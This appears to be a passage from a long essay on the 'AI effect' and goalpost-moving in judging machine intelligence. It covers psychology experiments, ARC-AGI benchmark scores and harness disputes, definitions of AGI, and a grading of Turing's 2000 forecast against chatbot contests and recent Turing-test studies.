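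Language models are harder for Brooks's account to explain, because people routinely dismiss them as pattern matching even though nobody can fully trace how a model arrives at a given answer. A defender of Brooks could reply that a one-line description is enough to make a model stop seeming magical, whether or not it explains much.

Another explanation is that successful techniques get new names and are no longer considered part of the field, as happened with the symbolic-mathematics programs. This explains why people stop calling a technique "AI" without assuming that their idea of intelligence has changed. It fits the periods when researchers avoided the term because it put off funders, but fits the present badly because companies now apply the term to products they would once have sold as plain software.

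Larry Tesler blamed human vanity for this shift. A kinder explanation is that people learn the task never needed general ability, as Hofstadter said he had. *Summits and Goalposts*, a blog post by gus1365199, adds that machines that nearly match a human ability can reveal criteria people already held but had never stated. For example, until AI companions arrived, nobody had needed to say that online friends would meet if they happened to be nearby. But anyone can claim afterward to have held such a criterion all along.

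Anecdotes rarely show whether people stop counting a task as intelligence out of vanity or because they have learned something about the task. When Hofstadter exempted Kasparov, he may have been making an unjustified exception for a human, or he may have correctly observed that people and machines play chess differently. Psychologists have therefore tried experiments to tell the two apart.

### Santoro and Monin's experiments

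In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants to test whether people defend human uniqueness. According to Simmons (2023) in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they began discussing the idea when the program AlphaGo was beating the best Go players and people who talked about it kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. Santoro and Monin drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others, and wondered whether people had come to treat AI as another such group.

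They started from a list of 20 attributes, ten of which they considered shared with AI: logic, language, memory, communication, computation, prediction, rule-following, face recognition, sensing heat, and sensing sound. They considered the other ten distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humor, desires, a personality, and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, feeling happy, and feeling love. To check the division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, with a small gap on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones.

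In the main experiment, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article on the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. With roughly 400 people in each group, an experiment can usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so a reliable difference may still be small.

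In the remaining studies, Santoro and Monin checked for other possible causes of the effect. People might have been reacting to any nonhuman thing they saw in human terms, or participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted and gone along with it. They also found that merely mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce the effect.

Santoro and Monin predicted that people who read about AI would rate attributes shared with machines, such as logic and language, as less essential to being human, but those ratings did not fall. This seriously limits how far the experiments support the popular account of the AI effect, in which people discount a task after a machine does it, as the critics Pamela McCorduck described did. Santoro and Monin's participants instead gave more weight to other attributes. They were also judging what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence.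 Someone can think love is essential to being human and still consider a machine without it highly intelligent.

The experiments support the claim that news of AI makes people stress what sets humans apart. They don't show that such news changes what people count as thinking, though readers can easily take the paper as proof of McCorduck's claim because it uses the name "AI effect". Putting more weight on love or spirituality makes no difference to I. J. Good's forecast, which concerned intellectual activities, but it could affect the verdict on someone who had promised "humanlike" intelligence.

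In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin point out that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they leave open whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by them. Cha, Baek and colleagues had already found the same pattern in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020), where people prompted to compare humans with machines tended to regard qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human.

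### An experiment that did find demotion

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) got the result that Santoro and Monin had expected but not found. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* describes three experiments with 920 Chinese participants on agency, psychologists' term for the capacity to think and act. In the first, 80 people read that robots, a term that here included ChatGPT, had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and 80 read nothing. All of them rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

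| What participants read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Robots have high agency | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots have low agency | 5.20 |

The high-agency readers scored a little under half a standard deviation below those who read nothing. In the second experiment, with 350 people, Xu and colleagues found a similar drop, and reading about capable robots made people more inclined to agree that the line between humans and machines was blurring. In the third, 330 people all read about progress in robotics. Half then read that robots' agency now resembled ours, and half that the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The first group rated agency as less essential for humans, but the difference accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in ratings.

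Xu and colleagues think their results differ from Santoro and Monin's because the earlier list included abilities such as computation and sound detection, which people have long associated with machines and so had little reason to demote further. This can explain only part of the difference, since communication was on both lists. The scales may matter more, because Santoro and Monin asked about humans alone, whereas Xu and colleagues asked people to compare humans with robots. A person who has just read how well ChatGPT plans could move the rating toward the robot end because planning now seems more essential to robots, without thinking it any less essential to people. All three averages in the table are still on the human side of the midpoint of 4.

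Social identity theory can also accommodate different results. Santoro and Monin's participants raised their ratings of distinctively human traits and left those shared with machines unchanged, while Xu and colleagues' participants lowered their ratings of shared traits and left feelings, desires and personality unchanged. Both teams count their result as support for the theory. Some evidence also suggests that people sometimes don't defend the boundary between humans and machines at all. *AI-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which machines' social and emotional abilities led people to credit them with humanlike minds, and then to see actual people as less human. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that treating language models as humanlike made people's own minds seem richer to them but other people's minds less unique.

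### Judging creative work

Experiments on creativity come closer to the popular claim, because participants judge the work itself. Hedrih (2023), in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, reports four experiments in which people found the same artwork less creative when told that AI had made it. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Because the artwork didn't change, learning about the task can't easily explain the difference. In *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, students who weren't told who had made each work rated AI and human works as about equally creative overall and gave the AI poems higher scores, though they judged only four poems and four paintings.

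These experiments show people applying different standards to humans and machines at one moment, but the AI effect is a change over time. To measure that change, researchers need the same people to judge the same thing twice. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a study in which participants rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, with a control idea used to detect changes in their standards. A lower rating for the unchanged idea would mean the raters had become stricter, and the researchers could allow for this when deciding whether the later ideas were better. Nobody made such a measurement for chess, so claims about how opinion shifted rest on what a few prominent people said.

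Over the longer run, the use of the word "creative" may be moving against the AI effect. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) presents two analyses of text collections suggesting that people increasingly call AI creative, but it calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. The most famous convert is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016 and had as much reason as almost anyone to defend human uniqueness. He said afterward that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw its 37th move in the second game, which he called "really creative and beautiful".

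*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which quotes him, also gives a reason to be less impressed, namely that a new move in a known game belongs to the lower levels of creativity in the philosopher Margaret Boden's scheme. Boden published that scheme in 1990, so a critic who applies it to AlphaGo is using a standard that predates the result.

### Concepts that widen and narrow

People can shift a standard even when they have nothing to defend. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, they gradually made blue dots rarer. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to be consistent. The same thing happened when threatening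 faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. When the researchers made blue dots more common, participants called fewer shades blue.

The narrowing looks a little like the AI effect. A checkers program seemed clever when few programs did anything clever, and it seems dull beside thousands of better ones. But Levari and colleagues found that judgments changed for the bluish-purple dots at the border, while people still called very blue dots blue. Deep Blue was clearly a strong chess player, not a borderline case. The finding might help explain why a 2015 chatbot no longer impresses anyone, but it doesn't explain why people would discount a whole game after a machine had mastered it.

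The widening applies more naturally to machines' mistakes. As gross blunders by AI systems become rarer, critics may start to treat slips they would once have ignored as proof that the system understands nothing. Their list of failures could then stay as long as ever without any dishonesty. This is only an analogy, though, because the dots varied along a single scale and participants judged them in one sitting, while opinion about chess changed over decades of argument.

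### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake of crediting a machine with intelligence it lacks. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned part of the sentence into a reply, swapping the pronouns. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", the program replied "your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it used a stock remark such as "please go on".

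Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily users credited ELIZA with understanding. He later wrote that very short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's output became known as the ELIZA effect. Hofstadter's example is a naive customer who thinks a cash machine is grateful because it displays "THANK YOU".

Weizenbaum may have overstated how deluded his users were. The sociologist Sherry Turkle found that many of them avoided questions that would confuse the program, to keep up the illusion. Someone who confides in ELIZA may just want to talk, without believing that anything is listening.

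Proponents who rely on an imagined observer from 1995, who would call today's systems intelligent, assume that first impressions are accurate and that familiarity distorts judgment. The ELIZA effect is a problem for them because the first impression of ELIZA was wrong. A user who was charmed by the program and then read its code might well have said that it was only matching keywords. The user would have been right, even though this response sounds exactly like the AI effect.

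## When a changed standard is a correction and when it is an evasion

A user of the chatbot ELIZA might take its replies as a sign that it understands him, then read its code and decide that it never did. His standard is still whether the program understands him, but he has learned that its replies are an unreliable sign of that. Critics of AI often explain their own changes of mind this way. Some of them are right, and others are abandoning a standard they had agreed to. To tell which, one has to know what the old test was for.

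### Targets and proxies

A target is what somebody wants to find out or has promised, and a proxy test matters only as a sign of it. Suppose a driving school examines everyone on the same route, and one learner passes by memorizing each turn. The examiner can reasonably ask him to drive somewhere else, because the route was only a way to find out whether he could drive. But if the school had advertised a prize for anyone who completed the route, it would owe him the prize no matter how he had prepared.

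The same event can be what one claim predicts and only indirect evidence for another. Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast included a computer becoming chess champion, so Deep Blue's win fulfilled that part thirty years late, regardless of how the machine chose its moves. For someone who had said only that good chess was a sign of thinking, the win meant that either the machine thought or good chess was a poor sign of thinking.

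It also matters who set the test. If one critic said in 1970 that an intelligent machine would play master chess, and another said in 2000 that it would write a good novel, neither has moved the goalposts. People who accuse "the skeptics" of moving them often combine statements from several people who never agreed with each other.

### Skill without general ability

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) traces the problem to two definitions of the field. John McCarthy defined AI as making intelligent machines, while Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Most researchers worked on Minsky's version, so they measured performance at tasks, and engineers found ways to make machines perform the tasks "without featuring intelligence". Hernández-Orallo adds that a test of a specialized system is partly a test of its designers,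 so one could say that Deep Blue's team beat Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. But he thinks it would be unfair to deny that some systems, especially those that learn, show some intelligence. He proposes judging specialized systems by their tasks and general ones by their abilities, including how they cope with problems they have never faced.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability that would also help them learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of general ability in a person, but poor evidence in a machine whose makers hand-coded its chess skill. In his view, people who complain of an AI effect confuse the intelligence of the programmers with the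 program they wrote.

This argument can also apply to machines that learn from data. A program could play a video game using a huge table that lists situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would use the move for the most similar one in the table. With unlimited practice data, it could play the game very well and still be useless at any other. Developers can thus produce skill with training data as well as with built-in knowledge. Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play and beat top players, though in a version with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

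Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, plus new experience, into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice counts as more intelligent.

### Saying what would count

An obvious objection to this argument is that a critic can attribute almost any success to built-in knowledge or heavy practice, and if he always does, no achievement could ever change his mind. Chollet's own paper gives a reason to worry about this, since it observes that people are reluctant to see intelligence in anything unlike themselves, such as an octopus. A critic who dismisses an achievement as mere skill should therefore say what he would accept instead. Chollet did so by providing a definition and a test, but many people who use his argument do not say what they would accept.

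The philosopher Karl Popper described the same problem in science. He held that a scientific theory must rule something out. If the thing it rules out happens, the theory's defenders can always rescue it with an extra assumption or a new interpretation, but a rescue that makes the theory harder to refute also makes it less scientific. Popper did accept repairs that exposed a theory to new tests. For example, a critic might have believed that machines can't think and therefore can't win at chess. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the critic could keep the first belief by deciding that chess doesn't require thinking. Under Popper's rule, this is acceptable if the critic then names a task that does require thinking and that a machine should therefore be unable to do.

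Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, judged whole series of changes to a theory. In a progressive research program, the changes lead to new predictions, and some of them come true. In a degenerating one, the changes only explain away results that contradict the theory. gus1365199 illustrates the difference with astronomy. Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding circles to their model to fit the planets' known movements. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Newtonian astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune.

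Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, later tried the same method on Mercury. He attributed the oddities in Mercury's orbit to a planet closer to the Sun, but nobody ever found one. His proposal was wrong, but it wasn't an evasion, because it could be tested. A critic's new standard for intelligence can likewise be honest and still be a bad one.

### Five checks

These ideas suggest five questions to ask when somebody replaces one standard of intelligence with another.

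1. **Did they offer the old test as sufficient?** If so, dropping it withdraws a commitment. They are free to do that, but they should admit that they were wrong.
2. **Did anyone point out the test's weakness before a machine passed it?** A weakness that people notice only afterward may be real, but it needs independent evidence, since a motivated critic can find fault with any test.
3. **Does the new standard predict failures that people then observe?** If a system passed by memorizing answers, for instance, it should do much worse on new questions of the same difficulty.
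4. **Would most humans meet the new standard?** If not, it can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence, though it could be one for I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine.
5. **Does the same rule apply to both sides?** Someone who discounts a success because the machine took a shortcut should also discount a failure that the test conditions caused.

The answers to the other questions can't outweigh a clear yes to the first. They might show that the new test is better, but the person who promised to accept the old one has still broken that promise.

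### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's test has had three versions, so it is a good case for trying out the checks. He published the first, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, with his argument in November 2019. It has 1,000 puzzles, each with about three pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or schooling, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

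ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet later set up with Mike Knoop, now calls this test ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning, so a puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level is the human baseline number of moves divided by the player's number, squared, so a machine that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

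ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the o3 scores on the first version of ARC-AGI, on which AI systems had long done poorly. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures for earlier language models, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports the 2025 results on the second version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is the source for GPT-6 Astra.

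| Version | Launch | Selected scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | GPT-3 (2020): 0%. GPT-4o (2024): 5%. o3 (December 2024): 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition: 24%. Opus 4.5: 37.6%. Poetiq's system built on Gemini 3 Pro: 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | Opus 4.6 (at release): 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026): 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra (September 2026): 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |

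Chollet suggested that a program which solved the first version of ARC at human level could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require humanlike reasoning. But he called this "highly speculative" and compared it to Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that work on chess would lead to broad abilities. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* quotes a later statement that ARC "is not an acid test for AGI". So ARC Prize broke no promise by replacing the test, although putting "AGI" in the test's name invited people to think otherwise.

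ARC Prize said much the same about Astra. Greg Kamradt, its president, wrote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", while ARC Prize said that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". These statements are consistent because the first is about the benchmark, which is a proxy, and the second is about AGI itself. ARC Prize also said it had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, but neither its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) nor the technical paper contains that statement. The paper did give a weaker warning, calling the gap between current AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target" and saying that new versions would be needed.

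The ARC-AGI series does best on the check for known weaknesses. In 2019 Chollet wrote that the test might have too few distinct puzzles to rule out shortcuts, that nobody had shown that its scores predicted anything useful, and that its all-or-nothing format was too limited. He suggested letting the solver interact with the puzzle and get feedback, which is roughly what the third version does. ARC Prize also held a preview contest for the third version in July and August 2025, when no system was close to passing the second.

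ARC Prize now believes that AI companies trained their models, deliberately or not, on enormous numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions of its test. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a puzzle, used ARC's own number code for colors, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC material, but doesn't show how much that raised its score. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also treats rising scores on the same tests as a sign that models had become capable of real reasoning. Both explanations could be partly true, but without a way to separate the two effects, people could easily choose whichever explanation of a score suits their view.

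Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful progress on his ARC test. Over the next four years, language models improved enormously at other tasks, but their ARC scores rose only from 0% to 5%. Chollet's was the kind of successful prediction Lakatos had in mind. When o3 did well on the test, ARC Prize expected the second version to be hard for o3, and AI systems did struggle with that version through 2025.

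The low scores on the third version are less impressive as a prediction. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation says it designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so early failures partly result from how it chooses the tasks. It did make one riskier guess, that even a machine that could solve the games would need many more moves than people, but this was wrong. With OpenAI's own setup, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves per level on average. ARC Prize reported the failed guess itself, which a group determined to protect a conclusion would probably not have done.

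ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 with the line "Humans score 100%," but that doesn't mean a typical person does. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize could keep it if at least two of them completed it, so up to eight might have failed. Many games had six or more successful players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate doesn't conflict with ARC Prize's claim, because some people could complete each game even though the average person would not have completed them all. A machine that scored 60% on the public games could therefore be above the average tester and still appear far below the 100% attributed to humans.

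**Even treatment.** The most heated argument was over the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Human players can remember their earlier reasoning, but the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. It also cut off the oldest part of the record of play once the record grew long. OpenAI complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh every turn. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

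According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that it needed one standard setup to compare different companies' models fairly. It also had good reason to distrust custom software. A harness from Duke University had raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another, so the gain came from a strategy that suited particular games. But OpenAI's two settings were ordinary product features that nobody had tailored to the test.

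In September ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features, and the foundation said it would list both kinds of score from then on. In April it had said that official scores would use no harness at all. A rule change that arrives with a much higher score deserves suspicion, but there are fairly good reasons for this one. OpenAI had raised the objection in July, before Astra's results, the new condition is closer to the one human players had, and ARC Prize kept the stricter score beside the looser one.

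ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Most people couldn't design a better AI system, so a machine that failed a self-improvement test might still be as intelligent as an ordinary person. But the test would be directly relevant to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

The series could end. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, AGI arrives when nobody can find a task that people learn more efficiently than the machine does. This meets Popper's requirement to specify what would count, but it is very demanding, because a machine could surpass people at nearly everything and still fall short because of a single task.

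### Lowering the standard

Standards also shift in proponents' favor. The simplest way is to test the new system under easier conditions than the old one. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

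A less visible way to change a standard is to keep a word but reduce what it means. Mark Gubrud, the physicist who introduced "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, used it for systems that rivaled the human brain and could be used almost anywhere that industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves out anything people do unpaid, and "most" allows many exceptions. Yet a score on puzzle games wouldn't meet even this definition, because playing them is not economically valuable work. According to TNW, OpenAI declared an AGI era based on the 99.9%, while Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

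Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AI developers favor definitions of intelligence that are convenient for benchmarking or selling products. They also warn that vague goals make claims about them impossible to refute. They criticize ARC too, suspecting that its main effect may be another competition for high scores.

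Financial interests can favor either an easier or a harder definition of AGI. Scientific American describes an agreement that gives Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reaches AGI. An easier standard could therefore free OpenAI from this obligation sooner, while a harder one could prolong Microsoft's access. Since October 2025, an independent panel of experts has had to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. This requirement takes the decision away from OpenAI but doesn't specify which definition the panel should use.

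Some apparent lowering of the standard for AGI is innocent. gus1365199 cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who recalls that around 2006 people used "AGI" mainly to contrast imagined systems with the narrow ones of the day, such as spam filters. Someone who calls a modern chatbot AGI may mean only that it isn't narrow in that way. They would be moving the goalposts only if they had earlier meant something stricter, or if they went on to claim that a forecast of human-level or superhuman AI had come true.

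This excuse is weaker for "superintelligence." The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word popular, used it for minds that greatly outperform people across nearly every field, and he explicitly excluded a chess program because it was good only at chess. In 2025 Microsoft published a post called *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, about AI that diagnoses difficult cases. A machine that diagnosed disease better than any doctor would not meet Bostrom's definition, for the same reason the chess program didn't, and it wouldn't fulfill Good's forecast either.

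## Turing's forecast for the year 2000, from wording to verdict

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted how well computers would imitate people in conversation by the end of the century, and how people would talk about computers by then.

### The game and the two predictions

Turing described a game in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", and the game became known as the Turing test.

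The percentage and time limit come from a forecast later in Turing's paper, not from the test itself. Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes, an average interrogator would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the test and the forecast separately, since the test could be a good one even if the forecast was badly wrong.

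The forecast is more modest than it sounds. An interrogator who tosses a coin is right half the time. One who recognizes the machine in 40% of games and guesses in the rest is right 70% of the time (40% plus half of 60%), so a machine recognized that often would still meet the forecast. People have often misstated the figure, sometimes making the forecast much bolder. A student newspaper article, The Dartmouth's *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999), put the interrogator's chance of being right at only 30%, and *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) put the computer's chance of passing at more than 70%.

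Turing left several things open. He didn't say who counts as an average interrogator, although *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that in 1952 he ruled out experts on machines. The machine might have to pose as a woman, like the man in the original game, or just as a person. The five minutes might be for each contestant or for both together. He also gave no number of games, and ten judges on one afternoon can't distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 60%. He wrote only that it would be "possible" to program such a computer. It is fairer to require an actual program, because no one could check a claim that such a program was possible in 2000 but never written.

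Turing's second prediction was that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He didn't say whose contradiction mattered or how rare it had to be. Earlier in the paper he had called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, but a poll is about the best way to check a prediction about what people will say. He expected the meaning of "thinking" to widen to include machines, which is the opposite of the AI effect.

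### The contests around 2000

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate people, ran from 1991 to 2019. In January 2000 Dartmouth College hosted it at a conference on the future of the Turing test. Six programs and four people took part. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), judges were right 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen. One effective question was what the letter M looks like upside down. Three of the four people were each mistaken for a computer by at least one judge.

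The contest's format differed slightly from Turing's because the judges ranked ten contestants instead of comparing one machine with one person, but that hardly explains a gap of 21 points. James Moor, the philosopher who coordinated the contest, concluded in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) that the results disconfirmed Turing's prediction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leading researchers called the contest an embarrassment because the field was so far from a program that could hold a decent five-minute conversation. That makes it less likely that a better program existed and nobody entered it.

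ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* reports that the programs failed again at Guildford in 2003, where nine judges spoke to each contestant for five minutes. The programs came closer in 2008. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* reports that the best one fooled 3 of 12 judges, so the judges were right 75% of the time. Fooling one more judge would have lowered that to 67%, and the forecast would have seemed to come true. With so few judges, luck can decide the verdict. In 1991 a program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges, so anyone who accepts a trial of that size would have to say that Turing's forecast came true nine years early.

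### Eugene Goostman

In 2014 the organizers of an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 33% of the judges, so the judges were right 67% of the time.

Temtsin and colleagues object that the organizers treated Turing's forecast as if it were the pass mark for his test. They are right about the test, but the objection doesn't affect the grading of the forecast, for which 70% is the mark. The small number of judges and the choice of character are more serious problems. Judges will forgive odd English and patchy knowledge in a foreign child. Turing didn't forbid such a character, though he may not have had one in mind. Even a grader who accepts the result has to record it as fourteen years late.

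### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Language models first kept judges' accuracy below 70% in a looser format than Turing's. In the online game *Human or Not?*, launched in 2023, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that they guessed correctly in only 60% of the games against models. But two minutes is short, and players could not compare the model with a human in the same game.

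Jones and Bergen (2026) made that comparison in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, after first reporting their main results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Conversations had a median of 8 messages in 4.2 minutes.

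The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s included to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine. One prompt instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. A second "persona" prompt also instructed it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona prompt because it did best of five in an exploratory study.

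They later repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and games of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5.

Jones and Bergen report how often interrogators took the machine for the human. Turing's forecast was about the rate of correct identification, which is 100% minus that percentage.

| Machine and prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
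|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 31% | 24% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 41% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 55% | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 72% | 58% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 74% | 53% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 83% | 75% | – |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% | 83% |

With the persona prompt, every model met Turing's forecast in every group. Across both five-minute studies, interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time and mistook the machine for the real person in the other 73% of games.

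Without the persona, the verdict depends on the interrogators. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met the forecast with the Prolific participants and narrowly missed it with the students, who may have done better because they could ask each other about campus life. Turing's phrase "an average interrogator" is too vague to settle which group should count.

The ELIZA results suggest that meeting the forecast doesn't prove much. The Prolific participants were right in 53 of 73 games against ELIZA. With two more mistakes, their accuracy would have fallen just below 70%, and a program from the 1960s would have met Turing's forecast in that group. Many who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI system. Judges in 2000 had no experience of polite chatbots, so they had no reason to be misled in this way. Scores in this game therefore depend partly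 on what people believe about machines at the time.

One objection is that the persona was a trick. Temtsin and colleagues compare similar prompts in an earlier experiment, which told the model to be young, sassy and bad at math, with Goostman's character. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a machine which only seemed plausible would still lose to a real person at least half the time. Turing's own paper supports them on the forecast. In his sample dialogue, a contestant refuses to write a sonnet ("I never could write poetry") and takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers, then gets the sum wrong. He plainly expected the machine to hide its strengths. The objection is stronger against the further claim that a machine which wins this way must be intelligent.

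### Later tests and objections

In a paper revised in August 2026, Temtsin and colleagues argue that claims of a pass are premature. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, setting no time limit and using the man-and-woman game as the benchmark. Interrogators were right in 36 of 37 games (97%) against GPT-4-Turbo, and in 16 of 37 games (43%) with a man imitating a woman. The machine failed badly by Turing's own comparison, and the 97% rate also fell short of his forecast.

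They suggest that the five-minute limit may explain earlier successes. Their own data barely support this, since the length of a game didn't predict whether the interrogator was right, and in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games people still did no better than chance against the persona-prompted models. The choice of model and prompt seems a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and it was prompted to use formal language in answers of up to two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that worked for Jones and Bergen.

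A Finnish experiment had a similar result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They set no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They also let the model write its own persona prompt, which partly answers the complaint that researchers do the machine's work for it. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. Even if all three had been right, accuracy would have been 56%. Judges often treated colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right.

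The study was small, and the software helped the model by telling it roughly how long the human's answer was. Other formats are harder for machines. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in mixed groups where everyone judged the others and was judged by them, and people only sometimes mistook the models for humans.

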